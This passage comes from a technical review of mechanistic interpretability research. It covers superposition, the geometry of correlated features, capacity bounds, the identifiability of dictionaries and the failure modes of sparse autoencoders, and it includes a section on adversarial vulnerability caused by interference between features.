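A word can also have a meaningful position on the map without being reconstructed accurately. Words with an R² below 0.3 formed semantic clusters. At width 200, the scientific words formed separate groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the autoencoder reconstructed many of them poorly. The autoencoder may place a rare medical term among other medical terms because they share directions, without storing enough information to tell that term apart from the rest.

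### Circles without co-occurrence

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from Apollo Research, argues that superposition cannot explain why a language model's directions for the days of the week lie in order around a circle. If any nearly orthogonal set of directions would work, nothing favours an ordered one. The results for months partly answer this objection, because an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct word lists produced an ordered circle. But some circles appear in networks whose inputs lack the correlations found in those lists.

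Prieto and colleagues explain these cases by distinguishing two kinds of feature.

- A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A linear classifier can detect it, and its direction needs no particular relation to the others unless correlations and limited space produce one.
- A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. A linear map can read the number itself, and plotting several such numbers together can produce a map or a circle.

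They tested value-coding features on two tasks. In the first, a network added two integers modulo 113, so sums wrap around as on a 113-hour clock. In the second, a network learned the compass direction from one US city to another for pairs of the 1,000 most populous cities. Each pair of integers or cities appeared only once across the training and validation data, so neither the integers nor the cities were correlated.

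A linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an average R² of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues then kept only the part of each embedding that encoded the relevant values, replacing more than 90% of the dimensions with their averages. They also tried removing only the part that encoded those values.

| Part of the embedding kept | Accuracy, compass directions | Accuracy, modular addition |
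|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding part | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding part | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The networks therefore used these coordinates and angles to solve the tasks. An ordered arrangement can come from co-occurrence or from a quantity the network needs, and we can't tell which from its shape alone.

Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the features are active together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that this check can miss indirect correlations. They proved that months form a circle in word-embedding models if how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. But the circle persisted at moderate embedding dimensions even after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute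 this to a hidden variable that controls the co-occurrence statistics. For example, January and February might each still occur with words about winter, so their directions could remain similar even if the two months never appeared in the same sentence.

### Correlations and adversarial attacks

Feature geometry also affects how vulnerable a network is to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed by a small amount so that a classifier gives the wrong answer, even though the correct answer stays the same. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to these examples when superposition formed.

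Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a classifier that receives some evidence for each class and has to choose the class with the largest total. It compresses this evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. Let w_s be the direction of the correct class and w_t that of the class an attacker wants the network to choose. Among all changes of a given length, the one that most raises the target's score relative to the correct class's alters the evidence for class i in proportion to

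wᵢ · (w_t − w_s)

If the directions are orthogonal and have unit length, this is 1 for the target, −1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The attacker then has to shift evidence from the correct class to the target, and a large enough shift changes the correct answer. If the directions overlap, small changes to the evidence for many other classes can also move the network towards the wrong answer. Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted change. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example.

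Correlations determined whether an attack on one network worked on another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with seven classes and width two from different random starting points, under three conditions.

| Correlation in the training data | Arrangement of class directions | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | Different from one network to the next | 5% |
| Classes linked in pairs | Paired classes at right angles, the rest free | 33% |
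| Neighbours on a circle often active together | Nearly the same cyclic order in every network | 98% |

Rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change their inner products, so the best attack stays the same. Two networks with the same arrangement of features therefore have the same weaknesses, even if their weights differ. Random matrices drawn separately would not share an arrangement.

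Stevinson and colleagues hypothesise that features often active together are arranged to reduce interference between them. The right angles between paired classes fit this idea, but the merged pairs that Elhage and colleagues found and the word clusters that Prieto and colleagues found do not. Width may explain part of the difference, since Elhage and colleagues saw right angles only when there was enough room.

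The same mechanism appeared in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had width two, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the source and target, with a correlation of 0.89. At width ten, the correlation was 0.16. Stronger weight decay had a similar effect to a narrower layer, even in models without a bottleneck. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

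Adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked inputs, reduces interference between features in toy models. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found about twice as much average interference in ordinary toy models as in adversarially trained ones. Adversarially trained models may have less interference partly because they store fewer features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that they dropped more features than ordinary models, and that the dropped features had higher average interference than those that remained.

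Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary, and that other weaknesses may matter more when a network has plenty of capacity.

### Noise to filter or evidence to use

The experiments support both accounts of interference under different conditions. Filtering works well for rare, weakly correlated features, particularly when the layer is wide enough to keep overlaps small or to give mutually exclusive features opposite directions. Using interference as evidence works better in narrow layers and for strongly correlated features, and weight decay favours it. Both mechanisms can apply to a single word, as with "Beatles". Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete mathematical explanation of when each mechanism dominates.

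The balance also depends on how many records are joined into each sample. With more records per sample, more words were active at once, but fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU autoencoder's output. Samples of 20 records may therefore make constructive interference look more important than it is for the features active at a single position in a text.

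Tied weights impose a symmetry that real networks need not have. The overlap wᵢ · wⱼ determines both how much feature j adds to the readout of i and how much i adds to the readout of j. But a poodle feature is conclusive evidence for dog, while a dog feature is only weak evidence for poodle. With separate decoder weights, these two contributions can differ.

Without tied weights, the inner products between feature directions are also harder to interpret. In a linear autoencoder, we can multiply W by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the decoder. The reconstruction stays the same, but the angles between feature directions can change, so reconstruction error alone does not determine them. Weight decay on both sets of weights does limit the possible angles. Prieto and colleagues leave autoencoders with untied weights to future work.

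They did find semantic clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, which suggests that the effect is not limited to autoencoders. However, they trained it to list the words that had appeared in the text, and its input and output embeddings were again tied. Like the autoencoder's task, this one rewards storing which words occurred, whereas an ordinary language model is trained to predict the next word and may keep only the information that helps with that.

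## What correlation does to superposition capacity

Autoencoders trained on word lists store correlated words along similar directions, which saves width but can make the words harder to tell apart. Whether correlation lets a layer hold more features depends on the decoder and on which quantity we call capacity. Shi and colleagues list seven that researchers have used, and correlation affects three of them in different ways.

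| Capacity | Definition | Effect of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Readable features | The number of features that a given decoder reads with an R² above a threshold, averaged over the data | Raises it for the best linear decoder, but can raise or lower it for a ReLU |
| Distinguishable supports | The number of supports with different activations when the neurons have limited precision | Leaves the number unchanged, but fewer supports occur, so the same number can cover more features |
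| Width for uniform recovery | The smallest width at which one decoder reads every k-sparse input to a stated accuracy | None, because the definition already covers every support |

Prieto and colleagues define superposition with a threshold on R², the share of a feature's variance that its readout explains. The number of features they count therefore depends on how often features occur together.

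### The smallest error of a linear readout

Measure each feature from its mean, and let Σ be the feature covariance, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. A linear decoder returns Mf, where M is the product of the decoder's weights and W. All the information passes through m neurons, so M has rank at most m. The mean squared error, summed over the features, is

E‖f − Mf‖² = ‖Σ^½ − MΣ^½‖²

where the norm on the right is the root of the sum of squared entries. The matrix MΣ^½ also has rank at most m. The closest matrix of rank m to Σ^½ keeps its m largest singular values, and the squares of the remaining ones are the remaining eigenvalues of Σ. Therefore

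smallest error = λ_{m+1} + λ_{m+2} + … + λ_d

PCA reaches this minimum. If the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, every eigenvalue is 1, so the error is d − m and the average R² is m/d. Correlation makes the eigenvalues unequal but keeps their sum at d, so the d − m smallest add up to less than d − m and the error falls. With the variances fixed, correlation of either sign therefore cannot make the best linear code worse.

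Suppose 1,000 features of unit variance form 100 clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.8 within each cluster and none between clusters. Each cluster contributes one eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 and nine of 0.2. At width 100, the best code keeps the 100 large eigenvalues and loses 900 × 0.2 = 180 of the total variance of 1,000. Each feature then has an R² of 0.82, compared with an average of 0.10 without correlation.

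Correlation increases the number of readable features by an amount that depends heavily on the threshold. The table gives the largest number of readable features possible with a linear code of width 100.

| R² threshold | Uncorrelated features | Clusters of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 125 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 111 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 105 | 133 |

Even without correlation, a layer can store the sum of two features in each dimension, which lets a linear decoder read twice as many features as dimensions at an R² threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.95, the clusters add only 28 features. The layer would need a width of 500 to reach an R² of 0.9 for all 1,000 clustered features.

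### Whether a cluster average represents its members

The code with an R² of 0.82 stores only the average of each cluster. If one member rises by 1 while the other nine stay the same, all ten readouts rise by 0.1. Two inputs with the same cluster averages give the same activation, so even a nonlinear decoder could not recover which member rose.

The layer predicts each of the 1,000 features fairly accurately, so one could still argue that it represents all of them. A later layer that depends only on whether something in the cluster is active would lose little. However, much of this accuracy comes from the correlation in the data. A linear prediction of one member from the other nine already has an R² of 0.78, so including the member itself in the average adds only 0.04. Even a layer that stored one member of each cluster and gave the other nine no direction could predict those nine with an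 R² of 0.64.

Prieto and colleagues' definition requires every feature direction to overlap another, which excludes features without a direction. But a very short direction along the stored member's direction would satisfy this requirement and barely change the R².

It seems more accurate to say that the layer represents 100 cluster features. Measuring the R² of each member's deviation from its cluster average could distinguish the two descriptions, and that R² is zero here. The merged pairs of Elhage and colleagues would also score zero, but the months in the word autoencoder would probably score higher because their directions differ.

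In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) propose a count that needs no threshold. They train a sparse autoencoder, calculate each latent's share of the total activation, and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares. With 1,000 equally active latents, the result is 1,000 "effective features". They interpret this count as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. But the shares depend only on each latent's total activity, so ten latents that always fire in the same proportions can count as ten, even though one neuron could carry them all.

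### Two binary features in one dimension

With a ReLU, more correlation does not always mean less error. Suppose two binary features are each active with probability p, and let c be the probability that one is active given that the other is. Consider two ways to store them in one dimension.

- **Opposite directions.** This is the earlier code h = f₁ − f₂ with a ReLU, which misses both features when both are active. This happens with probability pc, so the total error is 2pc.
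- **Merged directions.** The activation is h = f₁ + f₂, and the decoder reads both features as h/2. If exactly one feature is active, both readouts are ½, which gives a squared error of ½ in total. This happens with probability 2p(1 − c), so the total error is p(1 − c).

The errors are equal at c = 1/3. The table gives the R² of each feature at p = 1%.

| Chance that one is active, given the other | Opposite directions | Merged directions |
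|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 33% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.95 |

If the layer uses the better of these codes, sharing the dimension works worst at c = 1/3. At a threshold of 0.8, one dimension can hold both features if c is below about 0.2 or above about 0.6. In between, neither code reaches the threshold, so the dimension can hold only one of the features. Moderate co-occurrence is therefore worse for sharing a dimension than independence or near-perfect co-occurrence.

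The merged code is also the best linear code for two positively correlated features, and its R² always increases with c. Below c = 1/3, correlation would therefore appear to increase capacity in an experiment with a linear decoder, but to reduce it in one with a ReLU and opposite directions.

A third code removes the error completely. If h = f₁ + 2f₂, the four possible inputs give h = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a decoder can identify each one whatever c is. A single ReLU per feature can't do this, because f₁ switches on, off and on again as h increases. Three ReLUs can:

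f₁ = ReLU(h) − 2ReLU(h − 1) + 2ReLU(h − 2)

The four-value code is more sensitive to noise than the opposite-direction code. If activations are limited to the range −1 to 1, its four values are 2/3 apart, while the three values of the opposite-direction code are 1 apart. Noise of up to 0.4 can therefore cause mistakes in the four-value code but not in the opposite-direction code. A claim about capacity has to specify both the decoder and the noise, because without noise, one dimension could store any number of binary features by weighting them with powers of two.

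### Supports that a layer can tell apart

Shi and colleagues give a simple bound for limited precision. If each neuron's activation lies between −R and R, and two values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, then m neurons can distinguish at most

N = (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ

activations. The bound depends on the width and precision but not on the data. Correlation matters because it changes how many supports the layer has to distinguish.

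In the earlier example, 1,000 binary features are each active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, nearly all inputs have at most 20 active features, and telling those supports apart takes about 138 bits. If the features instead form 20 groups whose members are always active together, telling all possible supports apart takes only 20 bits. With 256 distinguishable values per neuron, the lower bound is 18 neurons for the independent features and three for the groups.

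When the frequency of each feature is fixed, the entropy of the support is highest if the features are independent, so positive and negative correlations both reduce the average information in the support. For example, 100 features that are each active on 1% of inputs carry about 8.1 bits per input if they are independent, but about 6.6 bits if exactly one is active on each input.

This makes the bound very different from the results for specific codes. In the two-feature example, the information in the support falls as c rises from 1% to 33%, but the error of the opposite-direction code grows because that code suits features that rarely occur together. The bound also doesn't account for how hard the activations are to decode.

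### The width needed to cover every support

Elhage and colleagues argued that representing features linearly makes them "linearly accessible" to the next layer. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that access can require much more width than representation. The paper requires a single linear decoder to read each feature with error below ε, for every k-sparse input with values between −1 and 1, and allows any choice of W and decoder.

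For a fixed ε, a width m of order k² log d is provably enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is provably necessary when k is small relative to d. The number of candidate features can still grow exponentially with m, but a linear decoder limits the number active at once to roughly √m, a limit that ℓ1 recovery does not have.

The sufficient width comes from choosing feature directions with coherence below ε/k and reading each feature by an inner product. Each of the k active features then adds less than ε/k of interference. For a million features, with k = 20 and ε = ½, the random construction needs a width of about 88,000. For 10,000 features it would need more dimensions than there are features, so it is useless at that size.

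Proving the necessary width is harder, because the decoder need not use the feature directions themselves. The argument has four steps.

1. List how strongly each readout responds to each feature in a d × d matrix. Its rank is at most m, and its diagonal entries are close to 1.
2. A matrix with such a diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If m is too small, every set of about d/(4k) features therefore contains a pair in which one feature's readout responds to the other by more than ε/k in absolute value.
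3. This forces so many interfering pairs that some readout must respond this strongly to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. When those k features are active together, their interference adds up to more than ε.

The final step relies on k particular features occurring together. Uniform recovery has to handle that support even if it never appears in the data, so correlation cannot increase the required width. Correlation could reduce the width only if we stopped requiring recovery on every support, for example because the k interfering features exclude one another.

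Garg and colleagues also prove that the same lower bound applies to binary features when each readout only has to indicate whether its feature is active. Adding a bias and a monotone activation function such as a ReLU doesn't remove the near-quadratic dependence on k. The opposite-direction code, where a ReLU reads two independent rare features from one dimension with an R² of 0.99, is consistent with this bound because it fails whenever both features are active. Those failures are rare enough to have little effect on an average over the data, but uniform recovery at k = 2 requires the readouts to be correct in those cases too.

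Feature directions can be similar without increasing the required width by more than a constant factor. Garg and colleagues construct codes whose feature vectors all point almost the same way because they share a large component. The decoder's vectors are nearly orthogonal to that component, so it hardly affects the readouts. However, these codes need long vectors, which weight decay discourages. If the feature and decoder vectors all have length close to 1 and the error is small, different features must have nearly orthogonal directions.

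### How the error criterion changes the width

When supports are random, the required width no longer grows nearly quadratically with k. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network that must decide, for every pair of features, whether both are active. The feature directions are random, every support of size k is equally likely, and each decision uses one threshold unit. Under these assumptions, the required width is of order k log d when k is much smaller than d.

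The constant depends on whether success means that the expected number of wrong decisions approaches zero, or only that all decisions are correct with probability approaching one. The expected number can be large even if few inputs produce any errors, because pairs share features. If the readout of one feature is far too high, many of the decisions that involve it can be wrong on the same input, and each one adds to the expected number.

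The definition of success and the choice of decision threshold together change the constant from 2 to 16 in the limit where log k is much smaller than log d. The difference is far smaller at realistic sizes. For 20 active features out of 10,000, the formulas give widths from about 2,700 to 3,900.

Li and colleagues do not study features that occur together. Co-occurrence would probably make the definition of success matter more, because it concentrates errors on inputs with many active features. A layer could then make more wrong decisions in total but get more inputs entirely right.

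### What a decoder could gain from dependence

Information theory gives a limit for a decoder that can exploit any pattern in the data. In *Universal Compressed Sensing*, Jalali and Poor (2014) treat the signal as a long random sequence whose entries may depend on one another. They round each entry to b binary digits, calculate the average number of bits needed to describe an entry given the preceding ones, and divide by b. As b grows and the decoder uses more preceding entries, this ratio approaches the information dimension of the sequence, which they calculate for several cases.

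- If the entries are independent and continuous, it is 1.
- If the entries are independent and each is zero except with probability p, when it takes a continuous value, it is p.
- If each entry repeats the previous one except with probability p, when it takes a new continuous value, it is also p.

In the last case almost every entry is nonzero, so ordinary sparsity is no help. Yet the sequence contains only about pd separate numbers.

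Jalali and Poor prove that, for sequences whose distant parts are almost independent, slightly more random measurements than the information dimension times d are enough for the mean squared error per entry to approach zero as the sequence gets longer. In *Optimal compressed sensing for mixing stochastic processes*, Gutman and Śpiewak (2025) prove that, under a mild further condition, no decoder can achieve this with a smaller proportion of measurements. They also note that ℓ1 recovery needs more measurements than this limit.

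We can use the definition to find out which kinds of dependence lower the limit. Suppose 10,000 features are each active 1% of the time.

| Relation between features | Approximate limit on the width |
|---|---|
| Independent, continuous values | 100 |
| Active in runs of ten on average, separate values | 100 |
| Active in runs of ten on average, one value per run | 10 |
| Binary values | 0 |

Dependence between supports does not change the limit, because describing a support takes a fixed number of bits, which becomes negligible as the values are given to more digits. Dependence between values matters only if it reduces how many numbers vary separately. If the values in the 100-cluster example are jointly Gaussian, each feature still has a component of its own, so exact recovery needs all 1,000 dimensions, although 100 are enough for an R² of 0.82.

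The limit for binary features is zero because, without noise, one real number can carry any number of bits. This is also why h = f₁ + 2f₂ can store two binary features in one number. At limited precision, the number of bits needed to describe the support matters again, so knowing which features occur together can reduce the width needed. Even without noise, structure can help a practical decoder, as it did for groups and trees.

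Without knowing the distribution in advance, Jalali and Poor's decoder chooses, among all sequences that fit the measurements, the one whose rounded values have the most predictable local patterns. It can learn these patterns because they recur along the sequence. Features in a network have no natural order, and the relation between the "dog" and "poodle" features does not recur from one pair of neighbouring features to the next. A decoder would have to learn such relations by comparing many inputs, which the theorem does not cover.

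The assumption about distant parts of the sequence is also restrictive. Gutman and Śpiewak point out that a stationary Gaussian sequence satisfies it only if entries beyond some fixed distance are independent. Systems that stay in one of several states for a long time generally violate it. A text's topic could create a similar problem by affecting many features at once, however far apart they are in the list. The theorems also assume a random W, so they do not give the limit for a trained layer.

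## When co-occurrence makes features impossible to identify

When W is unknown, several dictionaries may reproduce the same activations with equally sparse codes, so we cannot tell from the data which one contains the true feature directions. Whether this happens depends largely on how often each feature appears without the others.

### Two features that always fire together

Suppose features 1 and 2 are active on exactly the same inputs. If their values keep a fixed ratio, we can recover only their combined direction from the data, however many inputs we have.

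If the two values vary independently, the contributions spread over the plane spanned by w₁ and w₂, so the data determine the plane. But any two non-parallel vectors in that plane could be the feature directions, and every code would still have two active features. If the directions are orthogonal and the values are independent Gaussians with equal variance, rotating both directions together does not change the distribution of the values.

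Forbidding negative values narrows the choice of directions. Let w₁ and w₂ be orthogonal unit vectors, and let both values range from 0 to 1. The contributions fill a square with w₁ and w₂ as two of its sides. A pair of directions less than 90° apart would need negative values to reach points near those sides, but a wider pair would not. Turning each direction outward by 15° still reproduces every point but raises the ℓ1 norm by 41%. An autoencoder with two latents and an ℓ1 penalty would therefore do best with the true directions.

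If the active values range from ½ to 1 instead, no points lie near those two sides. The narrowest pair that reaches every point lies along w₁ + ½w₂ and ½w₁ + w₂. Its ℓ1 norm is 25% lower than that of the true pair, so the same penalty selects these two mixtures rather than the true pair.

When feature 1 is active without feature 2, the input lies along w₁. The true dictionary represents this input with one active feature, while a pair of mixtures uses two, so such inputs make the true dictionary sparser.

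### Which supports determine the dictionary

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), Hillar and Sommer assume that no two k-sparse vectors have the same activation under W, and that the data contain k + 1 randomly drawn vectors for every possible support of k features. They prove that, with probability one, any set of d directions that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes matches the columns of W up to order and scale.

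They argue by comparing subspaces. If enough activations come from one support, at least k of them must also share a support in the alternative code. The k true directions and the k alternative directions then span the same subspace. Because this holds for every support, individual directions can be identified from where the subspaces overlap.

The assumption about supports requires about 2.9 × 10²⁴ vectors when there are 1,000 features and 10 are active at a time. It also requires supports that co-occurrence rules out, such as one that includes poodle but not dog.

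*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) showed that far fewer supports can be enough. Its main condition, the singleton intersection property, is that for every feature i, the supports that contain i have no other feature in common. For example, if 10,000 features are arranged in a 100 × 100 grid and each row and each column is a support, these 200 supports have the property because each feature is the only one shared by its row and column.

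The theorem also requires every feature to belong to the same number of supports, and W to map different vectors to different outputs when their supports come from this list. Directions that cancel are harmless if no two of the listed supports together contain all of them. With noise, the error in the recovered directions grows at most in proportion to the noise.

A dictionary with too many columns can still contain most of the true directions. If each feature belongs to r supports, each surplus column reduces the number of true directions guaranteed to be in the dictionary by at most r − 1. In the grid, r is 2, so a dictionary with 100 columns too many still contains at least 9,900 of the 10,000 directions. This matters for autoencoders because researchers do not know how many latents to use.

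The proof still requires an extremely large number of vectors for each support. In simulations with small collections of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that a small fraction of that number was usually enough.

Random supports can make the problem much easier. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) proved in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* that when there are d features in d dimensions and the feature values are random and sparse, on the order of d log d samples are enough to determine those values. For 10,000 features, d log d is about 92,000. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers both the values and the dictionary when the values are sparse enough. Their result does not cover superposition with more features than dimensions.

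### What groups and hierarchies leave undetermined

Features that always switch on and off together violate the singleton intersection property. If a feature belongs to a group of eight, every support that contains it also contains the other seven. Sparsity alone cannot identify the eight directions, because any other basis of the group's eight-dimensional subspace gives equally sparse codes. The violation alone would not show this, because Garfinkle and Hillar proved only that their conditions are sufficient for identification.

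A hierarchy violates the property only for the child. Every support with poodle contains dog, but some supports contain dog without poodle. The data can therefore determine the dog direction, while the poodle direction remains uncertain by a multiple of it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write this ambiguity as an identity. For a parent p, a child c and any λ ≥ 0,

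f_p w_p + f_c w_c = (f_p + λf_c) w_p + f_c (w_c − λw_p)

The two dictionaries have different values and directions, but the same features are active in both and no values are negative. With λ = 1, a dog value of 2 and a poodle value of 1 become 3 and 1, and the new poodle direction is the old one minus the dog direction.

A negative λ is also possible if the parent's value is always large enough. Suppose dog and poodle have equal values whenever poodle is active. With λ = −1, the dog value becomes zero on those inputs, and the new poodle direction is w_c + w_p. This code is sparser than the true one, so a search for the sparsest code would return it.

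Peng and colleagues exclude this case by allowing the child's value to exceed the parent's. They analyse families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. In this setting, a dictionary with close to the lowest possible error recovers on which inputs the features of sufficiently common families are active, but it may not recover their directions.

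### How often a feature fires without its companion

For features outside hierarchies, Peng and colleagues assume that whenever one feature is active, each other feature is inactive with probability at least ρ, for some fixed ρ above zero. They also assume that the values of active features vary over their whole range in every combination, which excludes features whose values stay in a fixed ratio. They prove that, under these assumptions, a dictionary with m latents recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common.

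The guarantee is about the error averaged over the whole distribution, so it does not give the number of training tokens needed. Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 10,000 and its companion is missing in 1% of those cases. In 500 million tokens, the feature appears 49,500 times with its companion and 500 times without it.

Someone who knew which 500 tokens these were could estimate the feature's direction fairly well. Suppose 50 other features are active on each token, with values of 1 and nearly orthogonal directions. Averaging the 500 activations and subtracting the average activation of ordinary tokens leaves a squared error of about 50/500 = 0.1, so the estimate has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the true direction. If the companion were missing in only 0.01% of cases, there would be five such tokens and the similarity would be about 0.30.

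The autoencoder's training data doesn't mark the tokens where only one of the features occurs, and using a second latent to separate them reduces the reconstruction error only slightly. Suppose both features have value 1 and orthogonal directions, and each appears 500 times without the other. A single latent along their sum reconstructs the 49,500 joint occurrences exactly and leaves a squared error of ½ on each of the other 1,000 occurrences, or 500 in total. A second latent could remove this error, but using it for another feature with value 1 would reduce the total error more if that feature occurred more than 500 times, or once per million tokens. Merging the pair therefore gives the lower reconstruction error until the autoencoder has latents for all features that occur more often than that.

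Tests on ordinary text could also give this merged latent a nearly perfect score as a detector of either feature. It is active on all 50,000 tokens with feature 1 and on only 500 without it, so it has 99% precision and 100% recall. But its cosine similarity with either feature direction is only 0.71, and it cannot distinguish the two features.

### Guarantees for sparse autoencoders

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an autoencoder with tied weights and no bias. It assumes that features are independent and have the same distribution, and that their directions form opposite pairs or polygons. An encoder that uses the true feature directions then minimises the reconstruction error, but its latents can have the wrong values. If two features with opposite directions have values 1.0 and 0.8, their latents are 0.2 and 0.

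Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where nearly every input has at most one active feature. Features that always fire in pairs never reach this limit, however rare the pair is, because both are active whenever either one is.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) give a positive result in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They model activations as sparse mixtures of underlying features and prove that their training method, which adjusts the biases of the latents to keep activity suitably sparse, recovers features that are identifiable under their definition. They also tested a practical version of the method on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues point out that such a theorem applies to real activations only if they satisfy its assumptions or a further result covers the cases where they don't.

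*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the training problem as piecewise biconvex. Roughly, while the set of active latents stays fixed, the error is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held fixed. Shi and colleagues report that, under this analysis, the objective does not identify the features in some cases, but caution that this does not prove that every trained dictionary has these faults.

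In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define identifiability as agreement between training runs. They prove that two autoencoders with low reconstruction error learn nearly the same directions and codes if three conditions hold.

- The decoder satisfies restricted isometry on the union of any two observed supports.
- Two independently drawn supports can share exactly one latent, whichever latent it is, so no two latents always fire together.
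- The values on each support vary enough.

These conditions apply to the autoencoder's latents, not to the network's features. If an autoencoder merges two features that always fire together, the merged latent can satisfy every condition, and every run may learn the same merged latent. Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as necessary for recovering the true features, since two conflicting dictionaries cannot both be correct.

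Even getting separate training runs to agree is hard. One experiment used autoencoders with 4,096 latents, trained on 512 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. In pairs of runs of a standard autoencoder, matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the overlap between the sets of active latents (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either) was only 0.40. Allowing negative values raised the overlap to 0.63.

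On synthetic data with randomly drawn directions and independent values, their most expressive model reached a similarity of 0.999 and an overlap of 0.997. The same design reached only 0.80 and 0.38 on Pythia. They suspect that optimisation is the main obstacle. Features in real activations are also dependent, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of this.

### What a decomposition should recover

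These researchers also disagree about what an autoencoder should find. Cui and colleagues compare latents with the features that generated the data. Peng and colleagues look for the features from which the network builds its representations. Nelson and colleagues avoid assuming true features, because nobody can check them in a real model.

The difference between describing the data and describing the layer matters when a network has merged correlated properties. In the narrowest toy models of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features shared one direction that stored only their sum. An autoencoder trained on such a layer can at best learn a latent for the sum. Its dictionary describes the layer correctly, since the layer does not keep the two properties separate, but it is wrong as a list of properties in the data, where they can occur separately.

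Detecting one of the properties requires separating them, because the merged latent will fail when the usual correlation breaks. The merged latent is better for explaining the layer, since two latents would misleadingly suggest a distinction the layer cannot make.

A merged latent can also appear when the network represents the properties separately. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and could use one word, "sidewalktree", instead of two. A network might still have separate directions for trees and sidewalks. To find out, researchers would need some inputs with only a tree and others with only a sidewalk.

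| What the network stores | Separating inputs in the training data | Activations on separating inputs | What could split the merged latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction for both properties | Any number | Same direction for both properties | Nothing |
| Two directions | None | Two directions | New data |
| Two directions | Some | Two directions | A larger dictionary or a different training method |

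The inputs should match in every other respect. If all the trees without sidewalks were in forests, a difference in activations might reflect only the forest. The comparison should also allow for partial merging. Two unit-length directions with an inner product of 0.95 differ by a vector of squared length 0.1, so the layer keeps a weak distinction that noise can easily hide.

Finding two directions shows that the layer distinguishes the properties, but not that the network uses the distinction. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature from the weakest, that it is present in the activations, to the strongest, that it explains the network's computation. The stronger claims require interventions. Researchers could change the activation along w₁ − w₂ and check whether the output changes as it would if one property replaced the other. If it does not, later layers may treat the two properties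 alike.

Comparing autoencoders trained on different data gives further evidence and does not require a list of properties chosen in advance. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on five selections of embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched one in an autoencoder trained on another selection, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For principal components, the median was 1%. The matches suggest that many latents do not depend on the correlations in one selection. But a merged latent would also match if its two properties occurred together in both selections, so the comparison is most useful when one selection contains inputs that have one property without the other.

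## How sparse autoencoders go wrong on correlated features

A sparse autoencoder can miss the feature directions even when the data are enough to identify them, because training optimizes only for accurate reconstruction and sparse activity. When features are correlated, a wrong dictionary often does better on these measures than the right one. The autoencoder may learn combinations of features (composition) or leave a general latent inactive when a more specific one is active (absorption). It may also mix features because it has too few latents (hedging) or because the number of latents active per input is wrong.

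### Latents for combinations of features

A toy experiment tested composition with four features, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Every input had one colour and one shape, and all four combinations were equally common. A small ReLU network with a layer of width two stored the colours in opposite directions along one axis and the shapes in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. The layer's activations therefore had the form (±a, ±b), where a is the value of the active colour and b is the value of the active shape.

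When a and b were always equal, all activations lay on the two diagonals. Autoencoders trained on them mostly learned diagonal directions, one for each combination of colour and shape. Only one of five runs with the same settings found any true feature direction. When a and b varied independently between 0 and 1, the autoencoders learned the diagonals even more consistently.

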